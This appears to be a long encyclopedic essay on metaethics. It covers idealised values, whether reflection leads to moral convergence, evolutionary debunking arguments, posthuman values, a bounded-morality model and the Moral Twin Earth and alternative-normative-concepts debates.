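Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) examines how anyone could choose among these further conditions. Carlsmith had long been inclined to think that people should value whatever idealised versions of themselves would value. To test this idea, he imagines a version of himself with something like full information, which he supposes would require a brain the size of a galaxy. "Galaxy Joe" shows him its favourite world, in which light bounces between tiny mirrored machines in enormously complex patterns. Galaxy Joe cannot explain the appeal, except to say that it is a little like happiness. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a terrible mistake.

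Galaxy Joe may have discovered something precious that Carlsmith cannot appreciate, or it may no longer care about anything that matters to him. A realist can say that one of these descriptions is true even if nobody knows which. Someone who thinks idealised attitudes create value will find it much harder to say what would make either of them true. The same problem arises in a smaller example. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about the book may regard it as brainwashing, but if she read it, she would think it had helped her see the truth.

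Full information may not be enough to pick out the right procedure whatever a person thinks of it. People who learn the same things in a different order may end up with different values, as the philosophers who read trolley cases in different orders did on a small scale. Facts also do not determine how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong intuition. Scientists can prefer simple theories because such theories have often proved accurate, but that argument is not available in ethics if no moral truth exists apart from the outcome of reflection.

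A person's present attitudes could determine how she should reflect, but she may be as undecided about this as about everything else. This approach also puts those attitudes beyond criticism, although someone can be wrong to trust a charismatic teacher or to avoid unwelcome books. If her idealised attitudes determine it instead, the account becomes circular, because she would first have to know how to idealise them. Requiring a procedure that she would approve of afterwards does not help, because, as Carlsmith points out, a person brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would be grateful for the brainwashing.

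Carlsmith also considers whether these problems matter much in practice. Many different procedures might lead to similar values. Even if they didn't, hardly any plausible version of him would devote its life to eating bricks, so he can safely conclude that this would be a mistake for him. One reader of the essay suggests taking small steps, so that each slightly wiser self decides how the next should reflect. This seems a good way to deal with exhaustion or panic, but the reader accepts that it would eventually lead back to the hard questions about which kind of reflection is best.

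Carlsmith ends up treating idealised selves as advisors whom a person can choose to trust or ignore. A friend worried that his own ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, and Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self's values. This is reassuring, but it gives up much of what the theory was meant to provide, because if a person may reject the verdict of ideal reflection, that verdict alone cannot show whether a change in her views was progress.

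### Evolved starting points

Ideal reflection also has to begin with attitudes people already have. Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that natural selection had an enormous influence on these attitudes. Selection acted on basic tendencies, such as the urge to protect one's young, and these shaped what people judge to be right. Almost everywhere, people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers and that they should return favours. Chimpanzees seem to feel a similar pull to help those who have groomed them or shared food. If humans had evolved more as lions did, men might often feel they ought to kill other men's infants, and the mothers might not resent them for long.

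Street uses this history against realism. Realists could say that evolution had nothing to do with moral truth. But then humanity resembles a sailor who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer. Some of its values might be correct by luck, but most would probably be wrong. Alternatively, realists could say that evolution favoured people who could recognise moral truths. This is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks a rival hypothesis is better. People who cared for their children left more descendants because the children survived, whether or not parents ought to care for their children. This explanation is simpler because it does not need independent moral truths.

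A realist may reply that reflection can correct any distortion evolution has caused in our moral judgements. Street answers that people can test a moral judgement only against the facts and their other moral judgements, so if evolution has distorted most of those judgements, it has distorted the means of checking them too. Her answer is convincing if the errors mostly lean the same way, as one would expect if they have a common cause. If the errors were scattered, comparing the judgements could expose many of them, as a detective can often work out what happened from several unreliable witnesses who have not spoken to one another.

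Another reply, from the realist Enoch, is that if survival is at least somewhat good, then evolution pushed people towards a true belief when it led them to value survival, even though nobody perceived a moral fact. But this assumes that survival is good, which is one of the judgements in doubt. *Reason monolithism* (2023) reports that the form of realism Scanlon defends avoids the dilemma as Street stated it, because it needs no evolved ability to track moral truth, but argues that it then faces another version of the dilemma.

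Anti-realists avoid the dilemma because they do not think there are independent moral truths about which our evolved attitudes could be mistaken. They still have to consider how evolution affects convergence. Humans are more likely to agree after reflection because their shared evolutionary history gives them similar starting attitudes. That history would also explain their agreement without appealing to moral truth. Intelligent creatures that had evolved as ants did might reflect just as carefully and agree among themselves that an individual's survival matters only when it is useful to the colony.

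### The case against convergence

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether, in reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and would want to bring it about. They call this widespread, accurate and motivational convergence. It would fail if only a few people reached the right view, if everyone agreed on a wrong one, or if people accepted the right view but didn't act on it. The motive they have in mind is a wish to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who fights poverty lacks this motive if they would not change course after learning that something else mattered more.

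They argue that much present agreement will not last. Almost everyone wants people to be healthy and prosperous, but health and wealth are useful for nearly any purpose. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure makes a life go well, can build hospitals alongside someone who thinks that people are better off when their preferences are satisfied. With far greater power to shape minds, the hedonist might create beings in unbroken bliss who have hardly any preferences, and the other might think such lives nearly worthless. Some agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation after a long campaign by the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

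Their main argument is meant to hold whether or not realism is true. If realism is true, careful thinkers may well converge on the right beliefs, but the truth might strike most people as bizarre. Some philosophers think that believing an act is wrong necessarily gives a person some motive to avoid it. If they are right, people may prefer not to find out what morality demands. Otherwise, people may find out what it demands and carry on as before, as many do when they accept that they should give more to charity.

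If anti-realism is true, there is no independent truth for people to find through reflection, and MacAskill and Moorhouse see little reason for people with different starting points to settle on the same view. Even two people who became utilitarians and cared only about pleasure would still need to agree on which experiences are best, including some that no one has yet had, and on what kinds of brain or machine could produce them most efficiently. They would also need to have agreed on how to reflect, for instance on how far their conclusions could depart from their initial intuitions.

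This demand for detailed agreement depends on a premise from an earlier essay in the series, that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. If many different futures would be almost as good as the best one, rough agreement could be enough. Someone who thinks a peaceful and prosperous world of free people would be close to ideal has much less reason to worry about disagreement over the details.

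MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider two reasons for optimism about what people would do with better advice and more money. Very capable AI advisors could remove many factual and logical errors, but people might do what politicians usually do now and choose advisors who take their values for granted. Great wealth might leave more money for altruism once people have satisfied their personal wants. Yet billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year, around 6 per cent of what their fortunes would earn at a 5 per cent return. Some personal wants also have no natural limit, such as a desire to own as many galaxies as possible.

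### A random walk through moral views

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same place and walk ten metres will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they could be very far apart. An accompanying diagram shows moral views moving from a common starting point, partly at random. It has no numbers, so the following example uses invented ones to show what it implies.

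Imagine moral views as points on a line, with two people starting at zero. At each step of reflection, each person tosses her own coin and moves one unit up or down. After n steps, the typical gap between them (strictly, the square root of the average squared gap) is:

gap = √(2n)

The typical gap is 1.4 after one step, 14 after 100 steps and 141 after 10,000. Shared influences slow the separation but do not stop it. If the two people moved in the same direction on 95 of every 100 steps, the gap after 10,000 steps would still be about 45.

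Now suppose that before each step, a person's position x first shrinks to 0.9 of itself:

xₜ₊₁ = 0.9xₜ + (1 or −1)

Someone who has wandered a long way from zero now moves back further than someone who has stayed close to it. If the two people again toss separate coins, the typical gap levels off near 3.2, however long they continue. The gap stays this small only if both people are pulled towards the same place. If one were pulled towards 20 and the other towards −20, they would end up about 40 apart. If people instead ran out of new arguments, their steps would become smaller and the gap would stop growing, but nothing would close it.

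The common point could be anywhere on the line. Two people drawn towards 50 would stay as close together as two people drawn towards zero, even if the moral truth were at zero. Convergence therefore needs a common pull, but does not show that the pull is towards the truth. Real reflection is also unlike tossing a coin, since a good argument should move people in a particular direction. The two sides dispute whether moral arguments would keep moving different people in the same direction, and whether that direction is the right one.

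### What could supply a common pull

Reflection would produce some convergence by correcting mistakes. People who disagree about euthanasia may have similar values but expect different consequences from making it legal, and better evidence would bring them closer. Smith adds that moral argument often produces agreement, which he takes as a reason to expect more of it. Derek Parfit went further in *On What Matters* (2011), arguing that the best versions of three rival moral theories support the same principles. He compared their defenders to climbers going up different sides of one mountain. If he is right, philosophers today agree a good deal more than they appear to. Critics have replied that he reached this result by revising the theories until they agreed.

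These arguments are mostly about humans who already care about many of the same things. A stronger case for convergence would identify something that could persuade minds with very different histories. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the arguments for the correct moral view might simply be much better than the arguments for any other. There is some support for this idea in mathematics, where people from very different cultures accept the same proofs. But mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a proof, and moral philosophers have no comparable test.

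They also suggest that the value of an experience might be part of the experience itself. Someone in severe pain does not seem to need a theory or an inherited opinion to learn that it is bad. If any creature that feels pain can learn this from it, humans and aliens would have the same evidence. This is probably the strongest case for convergence, because the evidence would not depend on upbringing and would point towards the truth. It would also give realists an answer to Street about at least one value. Street rejects this realist view of pain. An anti-realist can say that creatures evolved to dislike pain because those that disliked it avoided injury, which would explain their agreement without an independent truth about value.

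Even if the argument from pain succeeds, it covers only part of ethics. Someone can learn from a burn that her own pain is bad without learning that a stranger's pain matters just as much. She also doesn't learn from it whether knowledge has value when nobody enjoys it, or how much freedom to give up for safety. A shared influence like pain might therefore lead people to agree on some questions while their views on others continued to diverge.

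MacAskill and Moorhouse think this discussion counts against a popular intermediate view, that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs. Shared human preferences seem to them too vague to lead everyone to one narrow target, and anything powerful enough to do so would probably affect other minds too. This inference is weaker if the target is broad, because similar human fears and attachments could then produce all the human agreement that a good future requires, without influencing minds that lack them.

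### Trade and the value of the future

The future could also go well without general agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it more likely that a minority would find the right view and get much of what it wanted by bargaining. Suppose most people wanted a pleasant version of ordinary life, while a minority wanted to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could keep the Milky Way and leave all the other reachable galaxies to the minority, and both would get nearly everything they wanted.

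Groups would find it harder to reach a bargain if each wanted to use every galaxy in its own way. Threats could also make things worse than if nobody had bargained. For example, a person who did not care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless someone who did care handed over resources. And if a few people held nearly all the power, there might be no one to bargain for the right view.

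In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, provided humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. The arguments about convergence and trade later led him to raise his estimate to nearly 10 per cent, and after further analysis he settled on 5 to 10 per cent. Because an expected value is an average weighted by probability, 10 per cent could mean a one-in-ten chance of an almost perfect future and a nine-in-ten chance of one worth very little by comparison. The estimate is a personal judgement, and it depends heavily on the premise that only a narrow range of possible futures would be close to the best.

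MacAskill and Moorhouse advise people to plan mainly for a world in which humans, aliens and AIs would broadly converge. They think one person's efforts could do more good there, because much more of the future's possible value would be within reach. This is a reason to prepare for convergence even if it is unlikely, though it does not make convergence more probable. Someone who expected no convergence might otherwise conclude that she should seek power for herself, since nobody else would ever share her values.

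## Arguments that human ability limits our ethics

Nobody has reflected under ideal conditions, so present ethics presumably falls short of what ideal reflection would reach. Philosophers disagree about how large the gap is and whether people could close it by themselves. Some claim only that ethics is a young subject. A stronger claim is that present society is probably doing something terrible without noticing. The strongest is that there are values no human could appreciate, even after unlimited reflection.

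### A young subject

In *How both human history, and the history of ethics, may be just beginning*, the closing section of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argued that belief in God had long kept people from reasoning freely about morality. Few atheists had made ethics their life's work, and he reckoned that many people had studied non-religious ethics systematically only since about 1960. He thought it was too early to predict whether moral thinkers would come to agree as mathematicians do, so it was not irrational to have high hopes.

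Parfit's history is open to dispute. Confucius and Plato were discussing how to live more than two thousand years ago, and medieval theologians often gave arguments that an atheist can assess. Agreement has not followed so far, either. A reviewer of *On What Matters* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews observes that Parfit was by then very conscious of how much his peers disagreed. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, philosophers still divided almost evenly between three moral theories. But sixty years is not long for a difficult subject, and if ethics is backward because it is young, people of ordinary intelligence could improve it by continuing to work on it.

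The American philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that humanity is at a primitive stage of moral development. He thought it conceited to suppose that people already know the basic moral principles and only have trouble applying them. If he is right, ethics lacks something more fundamental than consistency or factual knowledge.

In his lectures *The Limits of Objectivity*, Nagel describes physics as developing in stages, each with a more objective picture of the world than the last. The first step was to realise that things cause people's perceptions by acting on them, so the world may not be quite as it looks. Ethics might advance in a similar way if people learned to discount the accidental features of their own point of view.

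Nagel's argument in *The Last Word* (1997) leaves open whether human ability limits our ethics. He points out that nobody could have known when science began whether humans were able to find objective truths beyond what their senses told them. He thinks the same is true of moral reasoning, and that people can find out only by trying.

### Wrongs that nobody has noticed

In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), Evan Williams argues that present society is probably guilty of serious, large-scale wrongdoing without knowing it. His inductive argument is that most past societies did terrible things their members thought acceptable, so ours probably does too. His other argument is that a society could be badly mistaken in many ways, for instance about animals, punishment or future generations. Each mistake may seem unlikely, but society is much more likely to be making at least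 one of them than any particular one.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 20 such questions and a society has a 95 per cent chance of getting each one right. If the questions are independent, the chance of getting all 20 right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, which leaves about a 64 per cent chance of at least one serious mistake. But the questions may not be independent. If whatever leads a society to answer one correctly also leads it to answer the others correctly, the chance of a mistake could be as low as 5 per cent.

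Someone might also object that past societies hardly looked for their moral errors, while modern ones have a free press and professional critics. That is a real difference, but Victorians could have said much the same about their own ancestors. There are also plausible candidates for a present moral catastrophe, such as factory farming, which many ethicists already condemn.

Williams concludes that finding society's moral mistakes is an urgent duty. He also wants societies to save resources and stay flexible so that they can change quickly once they find them. This advice makes sense only if people can find the mistakes. As with the historical cases, all the examples in his inductive argument are wrongs that people eventually recognised. The argument is a good reason to reflect more, but it isn't evidence that more reflection would be useless without better brains.

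### Bostrom's comparison with chimpanzees

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the stronger claim in *Transhumanist Values* (2003), which defends transhumanism, a movement that hopes to use technology to overcome basic human limits. Chimpanzees lack the intelligence to understand human ambitions, philosophy or the complexities of human society, and Bostrom suggests that humans may be just as unable to understand what "posthumans" would think and care about. Human life covers only a tiny part of the possible ways of living, feeling and relating to others, so some of the others may be extremely valuable.

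Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity far beyond what any human can now reach without new technology. He lists three such capacities, which are staying healthy, thinking, and enjoying life and responding to it with suitable emotions.

He gives several reasons to expect something valuable outside the human range. Some animals sense magnetic fields or navigate by sonar, so human senses are not the only possible ones. People also have special faculties, such as a sense of humour and an appreciation of music, and there is no reason to think a mind could not have others. This point about faculties bears most directly on new ways of valuing, because a mind with no sense of humour could know which sentences make people laugh and still be missing something, and humans might be missing something comparable.

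Bostrom also suggests that philosophers may have failed to settle the big questions because they are not clever enough. But Parfit's explanation, that the subject is young, would account for the failure equally well, and so would the professional rewards for disagreeing. The current disagreement therefore does little to support Bostrom's explanation over the others. Several more centuries of effort without progress would support it better.

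To make posthuman life easier to imagine, Bostrom describes someone celebrating a 170th birthday. This person has invented new art forms, speaks a language descended from English that can express thoughts no present human could have, and listens to music that is to Mozart as Mozart is to bad background music. The same person also enjoys games with friends, comforts people in trouble and works to reduce the suffering of wild animals. Nearly everything in the description is an improved version of something people already value, so Bostrom's most persuasive examples do not show new kinds of value. He could hardly have avoided this, and he accepts that people cannot imagine posthuman lives further from their own.

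### Cognitive closure

Other philosophers have considered a more absolute limit, which Colin McGinn named "cognitive closure" in a 1989 essay on how the brain produces consciousness. A type of mind is closed to something if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to understand that thing. A reviewer of *The View from Nowhere* in The New York Review of Books illustrates such a limit by noting that a dog cannot understand calculus, and that humans may be similarly unable to grasp the concepts a more advanced physics would need.

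Bostrom's claim about posthumans does not depend on this kind of closure. He allows that an ordinary computer could in principle carry out their thinking, and that a human language could express all their concepts. Humans would fail to understand those concepts because they lack the brainpower, just as nobody can picture a sphere in 200 dimensions or read and remember every book in the Library of Congress.

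His two examples illustrate different limits. The library has more than 25 million catalogued books, and a reader who finished one a day would need almost 70,000 years. She could understand most of them, but she lacks the time and the memory. Nobody can picture the sphere, yet mathematicians can calculate its volume. If posthuman ethics were like the library, humans could learn any part of it but never hold the whole in mind. If it were like the sphere, they might know a good deal about what posthumans valued without being able to see why it was worth valuing.

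If humans could never grasp some moral truths, human ethics may not be at fault for missing them. In *Moral Feelings, Moral Reality, and Moral Progress* (2023), Nagel argues that moral truths must rest on reasons accessible to the people they apply to. On that view, a reason no human could ever grasp would not be a moral reason for humans. Another kind of realist could answer that people might still be doing great harm, even if their ignorance excused them, just as a cat makes a mouse suffer though nobody blames the cat.

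### Whether unknown values could already be ours

Bostrom argues that people would not have to give up their own values to pursue posthuman ones. He appeals to Lewis's test, under which a person values something if she would want to want it were she fully acquainted with it. A glass is fragile because it would break if dropped. Similarly, a person may already be disposed to treasure a posthuman art form that she will never encounter. If so, that art form is one of her values now, even though she doesn't know about it.

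Nicholas Agar, a philosopher who opposes extreme enhancement, illustrates the idea with a man who likes music but does not yet understand Bach's Mass in B minor. The Mass may be among his musical values if he would enjoy it once he knew it. Agar then argues against Bostrom that posthumans with a much keener sense of smell might take a refined pleasure in the scent of dog excrement. By Bostrom's reasoning, that scent could be among our present values, but that gives parents no reason to want children who would love it. Vaccari, in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, reports both examples and agrees that the test fails in the case of the scent.

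Bostrom could reply that people already acquire some surprising tastes, such as a liking for very smelly cheese, and that nothing is wrong with this. But the man who learns to enjoy Bach uses the hearing he always had, while a woman who needed new senses and a much larger brain to appreciate a posthuman art form would have changed far more. If she then loved it, she might have had that disposition all along, or she might have gained it with her new brain. Lewis's test gives no clear way to tell which is true, and Bostrom's argument requires the first.

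### Bounded Morality

None of these philosophers explains in detail how limited ability would lead to moral mistakes. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, offer a mathematical model of one way it could. They represent the morally relevant world as a network, with a point for each being that matters and a line between any two that directly affect each other. A welfare function, U, gives every state of the network a score. The value of a course of action is the total of these scores over time:

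M = U₀ + γU₁ + γ²U₂ + γ³U₃ + …

The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later scores count for less. A mind without limits would work out the whole sum. A real one has to economise in two ways. It can treat many beings as a single group, which reduces what Kanwal and colleagues call breadth, the number of groups and connections it keeps track of. It can also stop after a certain number of periods, which they call depth. If b is breadth and H is depth, the mind has to keep the total cost of its thinking within a budget B:

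αb + βbHᵖ ≤ B

The first term is the resources needed to represent the situation, and the second is the resources needed to follow its consequences. The constants α and β are positive, and p is at least 1. Because both terms grow with b, a mind that makes more distinctions cannot look as far ahead. If p is 1 and the budget is large, doubling the breadth roughly halves the possible depth.

Regret is the value of the best available action minus the value of the one chosen, with both measured over all time. Kanwal and colleagues define moral progress as a fall in expected regret on the same budget. They illustrate the idea with a small social network of two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects them. A moderator can penalise only the extremists, or the extremists and the connector. These are the values of the two options, and a figure closer to zero is better:

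| Periods ahead | Extremists only | Extremists and connector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| All time | −0.634 | −0.955 |

Penalising the connector soon stops extreme opinions from spreading, so it looks better to a moderator who considers only two periods. But it also makes the connector resentful, and the resentment gradually spreads to everyone. The short-sighted choice has a regret of about 0.32. Too little breadth can do the same damage. A moderator who groups the connector with the extremists must treat all three alike, so she cannot choose the better option however far ahead she looks.

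A simpler example, invented here and not taken from the paper, shows the effect of depth on its own. An act brings a benefit of 10 now and a cost of 2 in every later period, while doing nothing scores 0. The discount factor is 0.9. To someone who looks H periods ahead, the act is worth:

V(H) = 10 − 2(0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ᴴ)

If she looks three periods ahead, she values the act at about +5.1 and does it. If she looks seven periods ahead, she still values it at +0.6, but at eight the value falls to −0.25 and she decides against it. Over all time the discounted costs total 18, so the act's true value is −8. Doing nothing would have scored 0, so if she looks only three periods ahead, her regret is 8.

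Looking further ahead corrects her choice without teaching her anything new about what matters. The benefit, the cost and the discount factor stay the same. She could acquire a new value only if the welfare function changed, and looking further ahead cannot change it. The model therefore supports the claim that limited ability leads to moral mistakes, but not the claim that greater ability would reveal new kinds of value. Kanwal and colleagues say that progress need not involve discovering new values. They list learning the welfare function as another possible source of progress, but set it aside and assume that the mind already knows the function.

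The model also leaves out an important kind of moral failure, which is giving some people's welfare no weight at all. Kanwal and colleagues introduce breadth as a matter of who counts morally, and mention Singer's expanding circle. In their formal definitions, however, every being belongs to some group and everyone's welfare enters the score, so a mind with little breadth handles people clumsily but doesn't ignore anyone. Slaveholders who gave no weight to the suffering of the people they owned had a different welfare function, and more computing power would not have corrected it.

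A further assumption is that the right answer is always the one with the greatest discounted total. Kanwal and colleagues describe several moral theories as strategies for approximating that answer with limited resources. Rule-based ethics, for instance, saves effort by excluding some actions in advance. They call these descriptions caricatures, and many supporters of the theories would agree. Someone who thinks it wrong to kill one person to save five would keep the rule against killing even if she had unlimited time to think.

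### Whether human thought is open-ended

In the model, a budget can grow without any change in the brain, and Kanwal and colleagues mention cultural, institutional and technological change as ways to expand it. Anyone could work out with pencil and paper that the act in the invented example is a mistake. A parliament can divide a complicated question among committees, and a library preserves arguments that no one could remember.

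Some thinkers conclude that human understanding has no fixed limit. A language has a finite vocabulary but allows an unlimited number of sentences, so people can always form new thoughts from familiar parts. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that humans can understand anything that any being could explain. Part of his case comes from the theory of computation. With enough time and paper, a person could do by hand any calculation a computer can, so a mind with more speed and memory would have no other advantage over a human one.

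Bostrom has already granted most of this, since he does not say that posthuman thought would be impossible for a computer. He can reply that speed and memory matter a great deal to creatures who live for about eighty years. Carrying out the steps of a calculation is also different from understanding it. In a 1980 thought experiment, John Searle imagines a man in a closed room who answers questions in Chinese by following an English rule book, without knowing what any of the characters mean. Some philosophers say that the system of man, book and room understands Chinese, but even if they are right, the man does not. Likewise, a person who worked through a posthuman's thoughts on paper might have no idea what they were about.

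The case for open-endedness seems stronger for moral conclusions than for ways of valuing. People can check a long argument in stages, divide it among themselves and write down the result. But fully grasping a way of valuing may require feelings as well as beliefs. Someone who has never grieved can read everything written about grief and still not know what it is to grieve. Similarly, if a posthuman cared about something in a way that required emotions humans do not have, people could describe its behaviour in detail and still be unable to share the attitude.

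### Whether the chimpanzee comparison carries over

Humans understand more than chimpanzees do, but they also wonder whether they are missing something, which chimpanzees do not do as far as anyone can tell. Humans have built instruments to detect radiation they cannot see and devised mathematics for spaces they cannot picture. Perhaps open-ended language and reasoning are the only threshold a mind needs to cross, and humans have crossed it. If so, a more intelligent being would be to a human what a brilliant person is to an ordinary one, and an ordinary person can usually follow a brilliant person's explanation if it is slow enough.

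A defender of Bostrom can reply that humans would struggle to know whether there is another threshold, since a creature below it might be unable to form the question that would show what it was missing. This is a fair reply, but it shows only that a further threshold is possible. We cannot judge from one large gap between species how likely another is.

People living 50,000 years ago probably had brains much like ours, but nothing suggests that they had an idea of natural rights. Much of the difference between their outlook and ours must be due to culture, and culture may be able to add much more to what people care about. But when scientists raised chimpanzees in human homes and taught them signs, the animals did not come to care about promises or justice. This is evidence that a brain can limit what any culture could teach it.

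### Whether radically enhanced lives would be good for us

Even if some values are beyond human reach, people may have no reason to pursue them. *Destiny and Desire* (Blackford, 2021) discusses this objection, which Agar develops in *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014). Agar welcomes moderate enhancement, which would raise people's abilities to roughly the best that humans can now achieve, but rejects radical enhancement, which would take them far beyond that. He holds that some experiences and ways of living that one species properly values may have no value for another. If he is right, posthuman values could be genuine and still not be values for humans, so human ethics would lose nothing by leaving them out.

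Agar also warns that radical enhancement would change the standards by which people judged it. Someone might give up things she was right to value, such as her attachment to the people and causes she loves, and be pleased afterwards, but her satisfaction would not show that she had chosen well. This weakens an argument for enhancement that Jonathan Glover made in 1984. He suggested that people might reach a limit in their ability to understand the universe, and that their descendants might be thankful if an earlier generation had improved human intelligence in time. Their thanks would prove little if the enhancement had also changed what they cared about. But Glover can also defend his proposal by people's present values, because they already want to understand the universe.

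Blackford replies that the values all humans share are few and general, and that a wish to go beyond human limits may well be among them. People also often make choices that change their values, such as having children, becoming doctors or learning to love classical music, and most do not want their values to stay the same for ever. He admits that radical enhancement differs in an important way, because nobody has yet lived a radically enhanced life, whereas someone thinking of having a child can watch other parents and ask them questions. He therefore recommends going slowly, through moderate enhancement, so that people can stop and judge the results.

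Vaccari objects that an unknown cannot be a reason for anything. A posthuman world would result from countless choices by people with different values, so nobody can say what it would contain, let alone that it would be better. He adds that greater capacities do not reliably benefit people. He recalls the example of Cynthia, who could have used her gift for understanding other people's feelings as a social worker but instead sells non-existent properties to vulnerable pensioners. He also challenges Bostrom's picture of human life as a small region in a larger space of possibilities, arguing that different species might have different worlds, none of them wider or better than the rest. Even if the space exists, gills or wings would not be worth having just because they would take people into new parts of it.

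The objection about unknowns seems too strong. Astronomers had good reason to build better telescopes even though they didn't know what they would see. Bostrom's claims are also more limited than Vaccari's criticism suggests. He argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, accepts that others would be wretched, and recommends careful exploration in small steps. But unlike an astronomer using a telescope, someone who had to become posthuman to find out what posthumans value would be changed by the process, and might not be able to return or might no longer want to.

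Bostrom is most convincing when he writes about things people already want. He cites a survey in which only 27 per cent of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond. When asked whether living that long would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no smoking, alcohol or stress, 64 per cent said yes. He may well be right that many people want longer and healthier lives than they first admit. But that wish is familiar, and it gives little reason to think that a longer life or a better brain would reveal a kind of value nobody has yet imagined.

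## Whether a new way of valuing could be a discovery

Suppose someone took that risk, became far more capable than any human, and now cared about something in a way nobody had before. Other people could describe the change in three ways. She might have discovered something valuable that they had all missed, as Antonie van Leeuwenhoek discovered bacteria once he had a good enough microscope. She might only have acquired a new preference, like someone who has come to enjoy coriander. Or she might have begun to use "good" and "ought" with different meanings from most people. In the same way, an American and an English person can argue about whether footballers wear helmets until they realise that they mean different games.

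Calling the change a discovery implies that she and everyone else were considering the same question, that one answer was right whether or not anyone accepted it, and that she reached it by more than luck. None of this has to be true of a new preference. Carlsmith could not tell whether his galaxy-sized self's love of moving light came from a discovery or a new preference.

Philosophers have mostly studied the problem through imagined communities that agree on the facts but reach different conclusions about what to do. Their arguments also apply to new ways of valuing, because anyone who cares about something in a new way will eventually think she ought to do something that others see no reason to do.

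### Moral Twin Earth

In the 1970s Hilary Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, just like ours except that its rivers and taps contain a liquid with a different chemical structure, XYZ. Its inhabitants call this liquid "water". Putnam argued that their word refers to XYZ and ours to H₂O, because those are the liquids each community has been dealing with. If a chemist here says that water is H₂O and a chemist there says that water is XYZ, they are both right and do not disagree.

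Richard Boyd, a realist who identifies moral facts with natural facts, later gave a similar account of moral words. On his theory, roughly, "good" refers to whichever natural property regulates how people use the word over time. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons replied in 1991 with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. They supposed that moral talk on Earth responds to how much good an action does overall. On Moral Twin Earth, people feel guilt more readily and sympathy less, so their moral talk responds to a different property, concerned with duties such as keeping one's word. People there otherwise use "right" and "ought" as we do, to deliberate and to criticise one another, and they usually do what they conclude they ought to do.

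Suppose Ana promised her dying uncle that she would spend his savings on a headstone, and nobody else knows. A local clinic could use the same money to restore several people's sight. On Earth as Horgan and Timmons describe it, people say she ought to give the money to the clinic, while people on Moral Twin Earth say she ought to buy the headstone. If Boyd is right, the two communities disagree no more than the two chemists do, because each "ought" refers to a different property and both statements are true. Horgan and Timmons think this is plainly wrong, because the communities are giving Ana conflicting advice. Their objection matters here because Boyd's theory could imply that a new mind was talking about something different from us, even when its values seemed to contradict ours directly.

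Boyd's defenders have questioned the example. *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) argues that Horgan and Timmons tell readers too little about the other planet, and that the apparent disagreement fades once someone fills in the details. Jorn Sonderholm argued in 2013 that the intuitions themselves are unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons defended them against him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. It seems risky to base a theory of meaning on how readers would translate a language that nobody speaks. But a realist who dismisses the intuitions still faces a harder problem that does not depend on them.

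### Eklund's problem

The philosopher Matti Eklund raised this problem in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017). He grants that two communities could use "ought" for different properties and both speak truly, which Horgan and Timmons found hard to believe. The other community's concept, which he writes as "ought*", has the same normative role as ours, so people use it in the same way to decide what to do and to advise and criticise one another, but it applies to different actions.

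Suppose that Ana learns both concepts and makes no mistake about either. She ought to pay the clinic, and she ought* to buy the headstone. These two truths are consistent with each other, but she has only enough money for one. So she asks which of them to follow:

| Ana's question | True answer |
|---|---|
| What ought I to do? | Pay the clinic |
| What ought* I to do? | Buy the headstone |
| Which answer ought I to follow? | The first, and pay the clinic |
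| Which answer ought* I to follow? | The second, and buy the headstone |

Asking about the concepts themselves does not help her. If people did more good overall by thinking in terms of promises, then perhaps they ought to think with "ought*", even though it is a rival to "ought". But that judgment would still rely on the standards of "ought".

Ana might instead look for a reason to follow one concept. The other community can answer that there are reasons* to follow theirs, as Eklund (2026) explains in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*. The same happens if she asks which concept is better or privileged, since theirs may be better* and privileged*.

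She could try to avoid such words and ask a factual question, such as which concept leads to fewer blind people. That question has an answer, but the answer doesn't tell her what she wanted to know, because she can still wonder whether to judge the concepts by the number of blind people or the number of broken promises. If she replies that people ought to care more about blindness, she is using "ought" again.

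McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, calls the resulting standoff an "alarming symmetry". Its consequences could be much worse than an unpaid clinic. Lau (2022), in *How to choose normative concepts*, considers a community whose word "right" refers to making people as badly off as possible. Its members could be perfectly accurate about what is right* and conscientiously do it. We would find them appalling, and they would find us appalling* for the same kind of reason.

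The problem arises for Boyd and for any other realist who lets something other than normative role determine what moral words refer to. Frank Jackson, for example, thinks that moral words refer to whatever best fits the deeply held beliefs that people express with them. Golub points out in *Quasi-naturalism and the Problem of Alternative Normative Concepts* that two communities could differ greatly in these beliefs while using their words in the same role. Eklund's argument also depends on there being many serious cases in which "ought" and "ought*" apply to different things, since a few trivial ones would matter little.

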